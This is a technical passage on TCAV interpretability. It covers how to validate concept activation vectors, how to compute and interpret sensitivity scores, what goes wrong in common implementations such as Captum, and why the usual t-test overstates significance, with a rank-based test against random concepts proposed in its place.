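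### Held-out accuracy, sorting and synthesis

The first check on any CAV is its accuracy on examples that were not used to train it or to choose the penalty. Accuracy on the training examples is uninformative because almost any labelling is separable in a large layer. Held-out accuracy also needs a baseline. When Martin treated a random set of photographs as a concept, accuracy stayed near 50 percent, as it should. The reference examples can also keep accuracy below 100 percent. Martin's CAVs for colours rarely exceeded 90 percent, perhaps because random photographs often contain the colour in question. Small test sets add noise. With 40 test examples, a measured accuracy of 75 percent has a standard error of about seven points.

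Sorting unseen images, as the previous section recommends, shows what the accuracy figure cannot. The usual measure is the cosine similarity between an image's activation z and the CAV v:

(z · v) / (‖z‖ ‖v‖)

A good ranking is evidence that a CAV represents the concept it is named for, but it doesn't show that the class prediction depends on that concept. Martin sorted zebra photographs by a CAV for "banded" and found that the ranking matched the concept remarkably well, although the TCAV score for zebras was 0. Sorting can also fail to reveal that a CAV has learned the background. In Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' experiments, the top photographs for "car" showed cars but also roads and buildings, and a ranking of whole photographs can't show which of these the CAV has learned.

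Synthesis is a way around this. Starting from random pixels or a photograph, the analyst repeatedly makes small changes to the image that bring its activation closer in similarity to the CAV. Small random rotations, crops and changes of scale after each step prevent the process from producing fine-grained patterns that activate the network but look like nothing recognizable. An image made this way for the "car" CAV contained vegetation and stretches of road, which were not part of the intended concept. Martin found that the starting image mattered little but that getting a usable picture took trial and error. He also warns of confirmation bias, since anyone who hopes to see stripes will readily see them. Asking someone who does not know the concept to describe the image would be a fairer test. Another limitation is that networks process synthetic images differently from natural ones, according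 to earlier work cited by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues.

For convolutional networks, a map can also show which parts of an image push the classifier towards the concept. Multiplying the CAV by the image's activation, number by number, and adding up the products at each position produces the map. Unlike the other checks, such maps revealed that the CAV for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, possibly as a sign of open sky.

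### High accuracy without the concept

The previous section's experiment with impostor photographs is the most direct evidence against relying on accuracy, because classifiers trained without the concept detected it almost as well as ordinary ones. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then subtracted from the original CAV the part it shared with the CAV learned from impostors. If v is the original CAV and u the impostor CAV, both of length 1, the remainder is v − (v · u)u. For "car", images synthesised from the remainder showed far less road and vegetation. The subtraction may also remove part of the car concept, because the impostors were photographs that the first classifier had mistaken for cars.

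They then proposed three measures of alignment, meaning the degree to which a CAV captures the intended concept:

- **Hard accuracy** is the accuracy on test photographs whose background the researchers have replaced with a random image, so that pasture no longer gives away a horse.
- **The segmentation score** takes the positive evidence in the map described above and gives the share that falls inside the object's outline.
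- **Augmentation robustness** measures how little the CAV responds to changes that leave the concept intact, such as a horizontal flip, added noise or a new background. If such a change moves the activation by Δz, the measure is 1 minus the average of |v · Δz| / ‖Δz‖.

They applied these measures to several estimators, including outline-trained CAVs and pooling. An outline-trained CAV learns from object outlines as well as labels, so that the evidence at each position matches whether the object is there. Pooling sums each feature's activation over all positions before training, so the CAV has one weight per feature and cannot depend on where the concept appears. With 50 concept and 50 reference examples, the averages were as follows.

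| Estimator | Ordinary accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Outline-trained | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Logistic regression, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Difference of means, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 15.5% |
| Outline-trained, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

When the background was replaced, the accuracy of the usual estimators fell close to 50 percent, which is the level of guessing. The network, rather than the CAV, may cause part of this drop, because a horse pasted into an unrelated scene is an unusual input and may produce a weaker "horse" activation. A classifier trained on such composites would show how much of the concept can still be read from the activations. The segmentation score also needs a baseline, because evidence spread evenly over the picture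 would get a score equal to the fraction of the picture that the object fills.

Augmentation robustness is the least informative of the three, because a CAV that represents nothing can also score high. Nearly all the values were above 0.9, but a random direction in a layer of 100,000 dimensions would score about 0.997, since it is almost at right angles to any given change in the activations.

On these measures the difference of means does slightly worse than logistic regression. This seems to contradict Pahde and colleagues, but the results differ because the data differ. Pahde and colleagues placed their artefacts so that the two images in a pair differed only in the concept. In ordinary photographs, roads often appear with cars, and averaging keeps everything that differs between the groups, so the direction picks up the road as well as the car. If 99 of 100 car photographs contain a road,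 the one without hardly changes the average but can shift a classifier's boundary. Accordingly, the classifiers improved as the training sets grew from 10 to 250 examples of each kind, while the accuracy of the difference of means stayed almost the same.

The consequences for TCAV may be milder than expected from these figures. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed scores for the concept "dog" in all 1,000 classes of ResNet-50, using photographs of dogs as the inputs. With every estimator, the logits of dog breeds rose along the CAV for about 70 percent of the photographs, compared with about 50 percent for most other classes. The scores from different estimators differed mainly by a small constant shift, which almost disappeared with pooling. An imperfect CAV can still identify the right group of classes, at least for a concept as prominent in this network as dogs.

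### When no straight boundary separates the concept

Held-out accuracy can be low because the layer doesn't represent the concept, because the examples are too few or too varied, or because no flat boundary separates the concept examples from the reference examples. For example, if the concept examples form a cluster in the middle of a ring of reference examples, the two averages coincide and the difference of means is only noise. If a more flexible classifier succeeds on held-out examples where the linear one fails, that is evidence that the boundary is curved. The simplest remedy is often to divide the concept into narrower ones. "Vehicle", for instance, may consist of separate clusters for cars, boats and aircraft, each with a usable CAV.

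Concept activation regions, which Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed in 2022, replace the direction with a region of the activation space. A support vector machine with a curved boundary marks out the region, and the score for a class is the share of its inputs whose activations fall inside. This works even when the concept's examples form a ring or scattered clusters. However, the score depends on where the class's activations lie, not on how the concept affects the logit, so it does not show whether the network uses the concept. Nearly all zebra photographs may fall in the region for "grass" even if grass has no effect on the zebra logit. The analyst must also choose how sharply the boundary may bend, and with few examples a very flexible boundary will overfit.

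Concept gradients, from Bai and colleagues (2023), still measure sensitivity as a change in the class logit. The analyst trains a smooth, possibly non-linear function g to estimate the concept from the activation, and uses its gradient as a local direction for each input. If f is the class logit, the sensitivity is (∇f · ∇g) / ‖∇g‖², the rate at which the logit changes per unit of change in the concept. When g is linear, its gradient is constant and the sensitivity has the same sign as with an ordinary CAV. A non-linear g can represent a concept that varies non-linearly with the activation, but the analyst has to train and rely on another model. That model can classify well and still have erratic gradients, and where it is nearly flat, dividing by ‖∇g‖² magnifies small errors. Because the direction can differ between inputs, the concept also no longer has a single vector to compare with those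 of other concepts. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues expect non-linear classifiers in general to be harder to interpret and evaluate than linear ones.

### Choosing an estimator

The difference of means is a sensible default for TCAV scores. It estimates the shift in mean activation from the reference examples to the concept examples, has no settings that an analyst could tune to get a result, and returns the same vector every time for the same examples. In Martin's test on stripes and zebras, it reduced the standard deviation of the score to 0.09, half that of the averaged support vector machines. It is also the natural choice when there are few examples or thousands of CAVs to compute. Its usefulness depends on the concept and reference sets being well matched.

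Penalised logistic regression and support vector machines work better for detecting a concept in new images, particularly when there are hundreds of varied examples. If the concept is an object and outlines are available, training the CAV with them makes it depend less on the surroundings, though it tends to respond more to textures such as shiny metal than to the parts that make a car recognisable. Pooling is suitable when the concept's position in the image doesn't matter, and it improved both accuracy and hard accuracy for every estimator in the table.

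The difference of means takes little compute, so an analyst who has already trained a classifier can also calculate it and compare the scores from the two CAVs. If one score is well above 0.5 and the other well below, correlated features are probably skewing one of the CAVs, and neither score is ready to publish until the analyst has used the maps and synthesised images to identify which CAV is skewed.

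## Computing sensitivities and the TCAV score

Once the CAV is fixed, the calculation moves to the upper part of the network, from the chosen layer to the class logit. Call this part h, so that h(z) is the zebra logit for a photograph whose activation at the layer is z, and let v be the CAV scaled to length 1. If the activation moves a distance ε along the CAV, the logit goes from h(z) to h(z + εv). The sensitivity S is the change per unit of distance as the step shrinks to nothing:

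S = limit, as ε → 0, of (h(z + εv) − h(z)) / ε

Nobody has to take the step to compute this. In a small step each coordinate zᵢ changes by εvᵢ, and the logit changes in response by about εvᵢ · ∂h/∂zᵢ, where ∂h/∂zᵢ is the rate recorded in the gradient. Adding up the coordinates and dividing by ε gives the formula that Kim and colleagues use:

S = ∇h(z) · v = Σ (∂h/∂zᵢ) vᵢ

The network has to run backwards once per photograph to produce the gradient, and the same gradient then works for every concept at that layer. The gradient differs between photographs because h is non-linear. (At the last layer before the logits h is linear, so every photograph has the same gradient and the score can only be 0 or 1.)

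The TCAV score turns these rates into one number for the class:

TCAV score = (number of class inputs with S > 0) / (number of class inputs)

### A small example

Take a layer with two numbers, the CAV (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, and four zebra photographs.

| Photograph | Gradient | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.80 + 0.30 | 1.10 |
| 2 | (0.6, −0.9) | 0.48 − 0.54 | −0.06 |
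| 3 | (−0.3, 0.5) | −0.24 + 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 4 | (−1, 0.2) | −0.80 + 0.12 | −0.68 |

Two of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.50. Photographs 2 and 3 are borderline inputs. Turning the CAV by four degrees, to (0.84, 0.54), makes the second sensitivity positive and raises the score to 0.75.

The score also depends on which photographs represent the class, because the sensitivity depends on where in the activation space the gradient is taken. Kim and colleagues use all inputs that carry the class label, including zebra photographs that the network misclassifies. In an experiment reported in an appendix, they altered a noise image and a photograph of something else until the network classified both as zebras with near certainty. The scores for stripes had a different distribution on these images than on real zebras.

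The number of photographs limits the precision of a TCAV score. *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial for Captum, an open-source library that explains PyTorch models, uses 50 zebra photographs. A score of 0.98 therefore means that one photograph did not count as positive. If the true share among all zebra photographs were 0.5, a sample of 50 would have a standard error of about 0.07, not counting any variation in the CAV.

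### What the count leaves out

Photographs 1 and 3 add equally to the score, though the sensitivity for photograph 1 is about 18 times that for photograph 3. If every sensitivity in a class were 0.001, the score would be 1.0, even though stripes would hardly affect the logit.

A score of 0.5 is ambiguous for the same reason. It can mean that the concept has no influence, or that it strongly raises the logit for half of the photographs and strongly lowers it for the rest. The example is closer to the second case, since the sensitivities for photographs 1 and 4 are large and have opposite signs. With real data, this can happen when a class contains two kinds of picture, such as close-ups and distant herds. Computing a separate score for each kind solves the problem.

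The count also treats a sensitivity of exactly zero as negative, as Schnoor and colleagues point out in their α-TCAV work. Exact zeros can occur in networks whose units switch off completely below a threshold. Suppose that 40 percent of the photographs have zero sensitivity and the rest are split evenly between positive and negative. The score is then 0.3, which looks like evidence that the concept counts against the class. Recomputing the score with the CAV reversed reveals the problem, because the two scores add up to 1 only when there are no zeros. Here both are 0.3, and the missing 0.4 is the share of zeros. The smoothed score that Schnoor and colleagues propose gives an input with a zero gradient a neutral value of ½, which would raise the score here to 0.5.

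### Measures that keep the magnitude

Kim and colleagues mention that one could replace the count with a measure that takes the size of the sensitivities into account. Several exist, and on the four photographs they give rather different impressions:

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV score | share of inputs with S > 0 | 0.50 |
| Mean sensitivity | average of S | 0.105 |
| Positive share of the total | sum of positive S / sum of all \|S\| | 0.61 |
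| Mean cosine | average of S / ‖∇h‖ | 0.09 |

The mean sensitivity is the most direct measure, but it has no natural scale. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the network's output unchanged but reduces every sensitivity at that layer to a tenth of its value. A mean of 0.105 therefore can't be called large or small on its own, or safely compared with the mean at another layer or in another network. One photograph with an extreme gradient can also dominate the mean.

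In the tutorial's results for stripes and zebras at one layer of GoogLeNet, two runs that differ only in their random images both have a score of 1.0, but their mean sensitivities are 2.20 and 1.08. Some or all of that gap may come from the lengths of the classifiers' weight vectors, because Captum's TCAV code doesn't scale them to length 1, and a longer vector gives proportionally larger sensitivities. Dividing each mean by the length of its CAV would show how much of the gap is due to length.

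The positive share of the total stays between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 when positive and negative effects balance. However, it isn't a fraction of the photographs, so 0.61 doesn't mean 61 percent of them. It also can't distinguish a class with large sensitivities from one with tiny sensitivities in the same proportions. The mean cosine removes the scale of the layer and indicates how closely the direction that most raises the logit agrees with the concept. Almost any two directions in a large layer are nearly at right angles, so even a mean cosine close to zero may be meaningful.

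Other variants change the type of concept or the scale of the score. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (2019) handles continuous concepts, such as the size of cell nuclei in breast tissue. It uses least-squares regression to find the direction in which the measurement increases fastest, and gives each concept a relevance score that is positive if larger values favour the class and negative if they disfavour it. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) subtracts 0.5 from its class-wide score, so that zero means "irrelevant" and the sign gives the direction of the effect. This makes the score easier to read but adds no information about the effect's magnitude.

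For most readers, a change in the logit is easier to understand than any of these. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the concept and reference examples, S × (μ₁ − μ₀) · v estimates how much the logit would change if the activation moved along the CAV by the distance between the two averages in that direction. An increase of 0.2 in the "zebra" logit multiplies the odds of "zebra" against a class whose logit stays the same by about 1.2. The analyst can report the median of these estimates, or better a histogram, next to the TCAV score. The estimate assumes that S stays constant over the whole distance, which is often false.

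### Where a local rate misleads

Suppose that s measures how strongly the layer represents stripes, and that the zebra logit is 5 × min(s, 1). The logit rises with s until s reaches 1, then stays flat. A typical zebra photograph has plenty of stripes, say s = 3, so its sensitivity is zero. If every zebra photograph in the sample is like this, the TCAV score is 0, which an analyst would read as "stripes count against zebra", even though removing the stripes would lower the logit by 5. The logit is saturated, meaning that more stripes cannot raise it further. Real networks usually level off more gradually, which leaves a tiny sensitivity whose sign may depend on noise in the CAV.

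Saturation is a particular risk in TCAV because the class inputs tend to have the concept already. For zebras, the method measures the effect of making an already striped animal slightly more striped.

Probabilities saturate even when logits do not. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022) describes TCAV with the derivative of the class probability p in place of the logit. With two classes, zebra and horse, the rate of change of p is

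p(1 − p) × (sensitivity of the zebra logit − sensitivity of the horse logit)

The first factor is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.001 when p = 0.999, so confident predictions have very small sensitivities. This doesn't change how many sensitivities are positive, but the second factor can. If a step towards stripes raises the zebra logit at a rate of 1 and the horse logit at a rate of 3, the photograph's sensitivity is positive for the logit and negative for the probability. Both results are correct, because the logit measures the evidence for "zebra" while the probability depends on its lead over "horse". A published score is hard to interpret if the authors don't say whether they differentiated the logit or the probability.

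One way to handle saturation is to use integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of inputs leading from a neutral baseline to the actual photograph. If s rises evenly from 0 to 3 along this path, the average rate is 5/3, and the photograph counts as positive. The Captum tutorial uses integrated gradients with five steps, while the library's default is the plain gradient. The two settings measure different things, so a score from the tutorial's code is not directly comparable with one from the formula above. The tutorial's score also depends on the baseline.

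Another option is to take a finite step and rerun the upper part of the network. The step has to be in the right direction and large enough. From s = 3, a forward step leaves the logit unchanged, and a backward step changes it only if it is longer than 2. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* also avoids a linear approximation of the later layers, and reports that its score, unlike TCAV's, can quantify sensitivity for a single image.

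Longer steps may also end at activations that no real input would produce. Many layers never output a number below zero. If an activation is (2, 0) and the CAV has a negative second coordinate, even the smallest step leads to a point that no photograph can produce. The gradient still gives a rate there, but it depends on how the later layers treat values they never received in training. Steps can leave the real activations even when the layer has no such limit. In the previous section's example, both numbers rose and fell with brightness, so a classifier's CAV that raises one and lowers the other leads away from the real activations. Keeping z · v within the range that the concept and class examples cover limits how far the step goes along the CAV, but the resulting combination of coordinates may still be one that never occurs.

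### Changing the concept in the input

A more direct way to find out whether stripes matter is to change the stripes. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines the effect of a concept C on a classifier's output f as

CaCE = E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)]

Here E is an average over images, and "do" means that the researcher sets the concept without changing the rest of the process that generates the image. Without the "do", the formula would compare images that happen to have stripes with images that don't, and the result would include the effect of any difference in background. The paper uses that simpler comparison as one baseline and TCAV as another. Three of its four datasets, including a synthetic one of bars and a coloured version of handwritten digits, are built so that the concept can be switched in each image, which gives the true effect. For the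 fourth, a collection of celebrity portraits, the true effect is unknown, and a generative model has to produce the altered images. The method can be applied to a black-box classifier.

The paper describes TCAV as "purely relying on correlations", which is accurate for the CAV but less so for the gradient. TCAV can still disagree with the causal effect measured by editing images. A CAV for stripes may also encode grass, while a careful edit changes only the stripes. Because an edit makes a full-size change rather than an infinitesimal one, saturation does not hide its effect. That effect also includes any route to the output that bypasses the chosen layer. The causal effect is usually averaged over all kinds of images, whereas TCAV uses only images from the class.

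Two results from the earlier sections provide some evidence that scores and sensitivities can conflict with what a network evidently does. Nicolson and colleagues found a high score for red in a network that did not need red, and Pahde and colleagues found negative sensitivities to a defining wing in their cartoon birds. Neither group edited the images to measure the change in the logit, so the size of the conflict is unknown.

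For text, people can make the edits. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) collected short restaurant reviews and had people rewrite them to change one aspect (food, noise, ambience or service). The difference between a sentiment classifier's outputs on the two versions of a review estimates the effect of that aspect. Abraham and colleagues compare several concept-based explanation methods against these estimates. Comparing TCAV with them takes some care because a TCAV score is the share of inputs with positive sensitivity to the concept, while a causal effect is a difference in output. The closest match to the score is the share of pairs in which adding the concept raised the output.

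An analyst who can edit the concept in the inputs should do so for a few dozen of them and check whether the resulting changes in the model's output have the same signs as the sensitivities. If they disagree, the edit is the better guide to the concept's effect, provided it changed nothing else. Captions, colours and words are easy to edit, but concepts such as "irregular blood vessels" or "ambition" are hard to edit, and a CAV may be the only practical option for them.

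### Models without a class logit

The formula works for any output that is a single number and has a gradient. The meaning of "positive" changes with the output, and sometimes the set of inputs does too, because without classes there is no obvious group to average over.

A regression model's output is the prediction itself, so Captum needs no target index. If the model predicts house prices and the concept is "garden", the score is the share of houses for which a small step towards the concept raises the predicted price. The analyst should choose the houses, for instance all those in one price range, before seeing any scores. Magnitudes are easier to interpret than in a classifier because the estimated change for a typical concept-sized step is in dollars.

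For CLIP, Wenkmann and Garreau differentiate the cosine similarity between an image and a caption, using CAVs from layers of the image encoder. The sensitivity for a single caption can be ambiguous because a step towards stripes might increase the similarity to "a photo of a zebra" and to every other animal caption as well. When CLIP is used to choose between captions, the difference between two similarities, such as zebra minus horse, is closer to what determines the result.

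A language model produces a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To test a concept's influence on a sentiment judgement, an analyst could ask the model whether a review is positive or negative and differentiate the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative" at the point where the answer begins. The logit of "positive" alone can mislead, because a direction that raises every logit equally would count as favouring "positive" without changing any probabilities. If an answer consists of several tokens, the sum of their log-probabilities can replace the logit.

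The layer also has a separate activation for each token of the prompt, so the analyst must decide at which tokens to take the step. If the step is at the last token only, the gradient must come from that position, and the CAV should come from activations at the same position in the examples. If the step is at every token, the sensitivity is the sum of ∇h · v over all positions. These choices can produce different scores for the same prompt, and the original definition does not specify which to use.

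### Differences between implementations

The sign convention in the original TensorFlow code can cause errors when someone copies only part of the code. *Gradient of activation arrays*, a question on the PyTorch forum, quotes the relevant function from a copy of that code. According to a comment in the function, the gradient points in the direction that lowers the class's probability, so the function counts a photograph as positive when the gradient's product with the CAV is below zero. Combining this gradient with the formula's test, S > 0, turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1. A training loss would give a gradient of this kind, and if it comes from the usual loss for classifiers, its sign follows the class probability and not the logit alone.

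The person asking had also mistakenly differentiated the layer with respect to the image. The result had one entry per pixel value, so it could not be multiplied by the CAV.

Captum returns a "sign count" and a "magnitude" for each concept in a set, including the random one. With only two sets, the random set's CAV is the reverse of the concept's, so each of the tutorial's pairs of 0.98 and 0.02 is a single result. The documentation describes "magnitude" as the positive share of the total, and its sample output shows values such as 0.66 and 0.34, but the code returns the mean sensitivity, which is why the tutorial reports 2.20 and −2.20.

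Captum also saves each CAV to disk under a model name and reuses it unless told to retrain it. If the analyst retrains the network but keeps the same name ("default_model_id" by default), Captum will combine the new network's gradients with the old network's CAVs, and the scores will look normal. A third implementation, PyTorch Concepts' *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score*, follows the published formula closely. It accepts any function from the layer to the outputs and leaves the significance test to the user.

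With any of them, a numerical check takes a few minutes. The check adds 0.001 times the unit CAV to the activations of a handful of inputs, runs the upper part of the network again and divides the change in the output by 0.001. The results should match the computed sensitivities in sign and, apart from rounding error, in size. If all the signs are reversed, the code is using the gradient of a loss. If the sizes differ by a constant factor, the CAV is probably not of length 1.

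## Testing a score against random concepts

Any set of photographs yields a CAV and therefore a score, so a score of 0.8 for stripes means little unless sets of unrelated photographs seldom score as far from neutral. Most analysts rely on a t-test over repeated runs to establish this. But that test measures how consistent the score is when the reference examples change, not how unusual it would be for a random concept, so most random concepts can come out as significant.

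### The original test

Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random reference examples. Each run gives one TCAV score, and a two-sided t-test compares the average of these scores with 0.5. If T is the average of s scores and d is their standard deviation, the test statistic is

t = (T − 0.5) / (d / √s)

Kim and colleagues reason that a meaningful concept should score consistently whichever random images it is compared with. They consider a concept significantly related to the class if a t-test rejects a mean score of 0.5. With many runs, a t value above about 2 or below about −2 gives a p-value below 0.05.

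Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction with m = 2, which halves the significance threshold, for instance from 0.05 to 0.025. They write that this further controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Bonferroni is usually described as controlling the chance of even one false positive, which is a stricter standard. The choice of m = 2 is a bigger problem than the wording. They don't explain which two hypotheses they count, and some of their charts for the image classifier GoogLeNet show three concepts at ten layers for a single class. Correcting for those 30 tests would lower the 0.05 threshold to 0.0017.

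They illustrate the test with the zebra class. At the layer mixed4a, the third of the ten, the concept "dotted" had a high score. The test filtered out the CAVs responsible, and among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important concept. This is encouraging, but it is a single case in which the right answer seemed obvious in advance, so it doesn't show how often a spurious concept passes.

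### What the software computes

The official code runs a different test from the one in the paper. Its `plot_results()` function, which summarises an analysis, uses a two-sample t-test to compare the concept's scores with those of random concepts at the same layer. This has an advantage over comparing the concept's scores with 0.5, because the neutral score is not always 0.5. Sensitivities of exactly zero can lower it to 0.3, as the previous section showed, and they would lower the scores of random concepts too.

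The function uses a significance threshold of 0.05 and does not correct for the number of tests. It draws a non-significant concept as a bar of height 0.01 with an asterisk, which hides the actual score. A reader who overlooks the asterisk could mistake the bar for a strongly negative effect.

If the analyst names one "random counterpart", all the random scores come from runs that use that single set of images as the concept. Otherwise the code pools the scores of all the random concepts and counts every run as a separate observation, even if several runs share a set of images. The number of runs also varies widely. The example in the software guide by Kim and colleagues sets it to 2.

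Other researchers also compare two groups of scores. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) tests concepts made of image patches and forms its control group by repeatedly comparing two random concepts. Nicolson and colleagues compare their CAVs with random vectors. Wenkmann and Garreau describe the multi-run procedure as dividing a fixed pool of random images into s separate sets, so more runs leave fewer images for each. For example, dividing a pool of 5,000 images among 500 runs would leave only ten images per run.

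The Captum tutorial defines its own test, which pairs the striped images with four random sets and compares the four "striped" scores with the four "random" scores using a two-sample t-test. However, each random score is 1 minus the striped score from the same run, as the previous section explained, so there is no separate baseline. The test again compares the striped scores with 0.5, but it counts every run twice, which multiplies t by √2 and doubles the degrees of freedom from three to six. If the four scores were independent draws from a normal distribution centred on 0.5, the p-value would fall below 0.05 about 18 percent of the time.

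The tutorial then compares sets of random images with each other, which should show no significant difference. All three comparisons use random_0 as the concept, so if that set happens to be unusual, all three scores are affected.

### More runs, smaller p-values

The p-value depends heavily on s, which the analyst chooses. Suppose the scores for a concept average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.15, regardless of the number of runs.

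| Runs | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 40 | 2.11 | 0.04 |
| 500 | 7.45 | below 10⁻¹² |

The concept is no more important in the last row than in the first, because extra runs only estimate the average more precisely. Each extra run takes some computer time and reuses the same concept examples, class inputs and network, whereas each extra patient in a clinical trial is costly and adds new information about the population. An analyst who keeps adding runs until the p-value drops below 0.05 also raises the false-positive rate, because each test is another chance to cross the threshold.

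With few runs, a test is likely to miss a real effect. *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, a tutorial for the browser-based model inspection tool LIT, tests a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The concept "acting", made from 28 sentences that mention acting, an actor or an actress, scores about 0.91. For sentences that mention music, the tool reports that the run was not statistically significant, and the tutorial concludes that music has no specific effect on the prediction. That conclusion is too strong, since a small effect could easily go undetected.

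### One concept set, many reference sets

The dependence on s matters more because the t-test has the wrong error rate for a concept that has nothing to do with the class. The error rate is wrong because every run uses the same concept examples. Schnoor and colleagues point out that a CAV is random because both the concept examples and the reference examples are samples, but the original test redraws only the reference examples. If the 50 striped photographs happen to lie slightly towards "zebra" in the layer's activation space, they push all 500 scores in the same direction.

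An idealised calculation, made for this reference and not taken from a published paper, shows how large the resulting error can be. It replaces the striped photographs with a random concept, for which a significant result is a false positive by construction. The assumptions are:

- The random concept and all the reference sets are independent draws from the same pool of images, with no overlap.
- The concept set is the same size as each reference set, so n = N.
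- The CAV is the difference of means.
- The class logit has the same gradient, g, for every class input.

Let c be the average activation of the random concept and rⱼ the average activation of the reference set in run j. The CAV in that run points along c − rⱼ, so the sensitivity of every class input has the sign of

g · c − g · rⱼ

The run's score is therefore 1 if the random concept lies further along the gradient than the reference set, and 0 otherwise. The average over many runs is the share of reference sets that lie less far along the gradient than the random concept.

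Suppose we rank the random concept and the 500 reference sets by their position along the gradient. All 501 are random draws of the same size from the same pool, so the concept is equally likely to have any rank. The number of runs with a score of 1 is therefore equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 500. As the number of runs grows, the average score settles at a value that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so a random concept is as likely to have a long-run score near 0.95 as one near 0.5.

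The t-test treats the 500 scores as independent evidence about the concept. It fails to reject a mean of 0.5 only if between 229 and 271 of the runs score 1. That range covers 43 of the 501 equally likely outcomes, so the false-positive rate is 91 percent. Lowering the threshold to 0.025, as in the original paper, reduces the rate only to 90 percent.

| Runs | Number of runs scoring 1 that gives p above 0.05 | False-positive rate |
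|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 to 8 | 36% |
| 100 | 41 to 59 | 81% |
| 500 | 229 to 271 | 91% |

Adding runs makes the test worse because it estimates the score of this particular set of images more precisely, and that score is almost never exactly 0.5. Comparing the concept with a single random concept does not help either, since the random concept's score also differs from 0.5 by chance. Under the same assumptions, two random concepts, each held fixed for 500 runs, differ significantly about nine times in ten.

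Relaxing some of the assumptions doesn't change the conclusion much. With a concept set four times the size of each reference set, the false-positive rate for 500 runs is still about 83 percent. If the gradient differs between class inputs, the scores are no longer all 0 or 1, but every run still shares the same concept examples. A concept set of the same size as a reference set shifts the score about as much as any one reference set does. Other estimators give different numbers, and no simple formula covers a support vector machine at an early layer, but the direction of the error is the same for any estimator whose CAV depends on which concept examples the analyst drew.

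Researchers sometimes run TCAV where the assumption of a common gradient holds. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, applied it to the last layers of two convolutional networks, which are followed only by averaging over positions and a linear output. Every run there gave a score of exactly 0 or 1. In their tests with Captum's default settings, 95.8 percent of the scores were 0 or 1.

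Their design also shows how easy it is to use a fixed random set in an analysis. For each real concept, they drew new concept examples and new random examples in each of 20 runs, so those scores don't share an offset. For the baseline, they compared one fixed random set with 20 other random sets. At a layer where each run's score is 0 or 1, such a baseline could average 0.1 in one analysis and 0.9 in the next.

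### Measured false-positive rates

*Robust Semantic Interpretability* has the best available measurements. It tests GoogLeNet on two pairings of a concept with a seemingly unrelated class: colours with "apron" and textures with "great white shark". With TCAV's t-test, the concepts were significant at every layer tested, even after correction for multiple tests. The paper's own method, which takes a finite step along the CAV and uses a permutation test, gave significance rates of 5 percent for colours and 13 percent for textures before correction, and zero after it.

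Because the two methods differ in both the score and the test, the paper also combines each score with each test. These are the uncorrected rates for textures and sharks:

| Test | Finite-step score | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation of the labels | 13% | 60% |
| Comparison with uniformly random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

The t-test rates are close to those in the idealised calculation. That calculation is compatible with the paper's explanation that the t-test underestimates how much the scores of meaningless directions vary, and that those scores don't follow a normal distribution. The numbers are rough, though, because each seems to come from only 15 tests. All six percentages match whole numbers of rejections out of 15, which suggests three textures at five layers.

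These concepts may not be irrelevant, either. The paper's classes were chosen because a connection seemed unlikely, but a network might use smooth texture as evidence for "shark", so some of the 60 percent in the top row may be correct detections. Rahman and colleagues instead trained a melanoma classifier on shuffled labels. Its largest TCAV effect was 83 percent as large as the typical largest effect in classifiers trained on the real labels. A large score alone is therefore weak evidence of something learned from the diagnosis, though the 83 percent is not a false-positive rate, because even a network trained on shuffled labels may respond to colour or texture.

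An analyst can measure the test's false positive rate without knowing what the network has learned. They take 100 random sets of images and run the complete test on each as if it were the concept, with the same number of runs and the same threshold as for the real concept. About five should be significant at the 0.05 level. If 60 are, a significant result for stripes is weak evidence that the network is sensitive to stripes.

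### Ranking the concept among random ones

The remedy is to make the random concept, and not the run, the unit of comparison. The analyst asks how the score for stripes compares with the scores of many random concepts, each with its own chance offset:

1. Compute the multi-run score for the real concept from s runs.
2. Draw R random concepts of n images each from the same pool as the reference examples, without overlap with them.
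3. Compute a multi-run score for each random concept in exactly the same way, with the same estimator, s and N. The same reference sets can serve for all of them.
4. Find the median of all R + 1 scores, and let D be the distance of a score from this median.
5. Count the random concepts whose D is at least as large as that of the real concept.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of random concepts with D at least as large) / (R + 1)

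If 3 of 99 random concepts are at least as far from the median as stripes, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04. The 1 added to the numerator counts the real concept itself, so the p-value can never be zero. The null hypothesis is that the striped photographs score like one more random set, which would make every place in the ranking equally likely. The formula does not require normally distributed scores, and its false-positive rate does not grow with s.

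With R random concepts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(R + 1), so reaching 0.05 requires at least 19. Rahman and colleagues used the same formula for their main method, an audit based on generated images. They compared each melanoma classifier with 18 classifiers trained on shuffled labels, so the smallest p-value they could obtain was 0.053. They therefore presented the results as percentile checks instead of tests at the 0.05 level.

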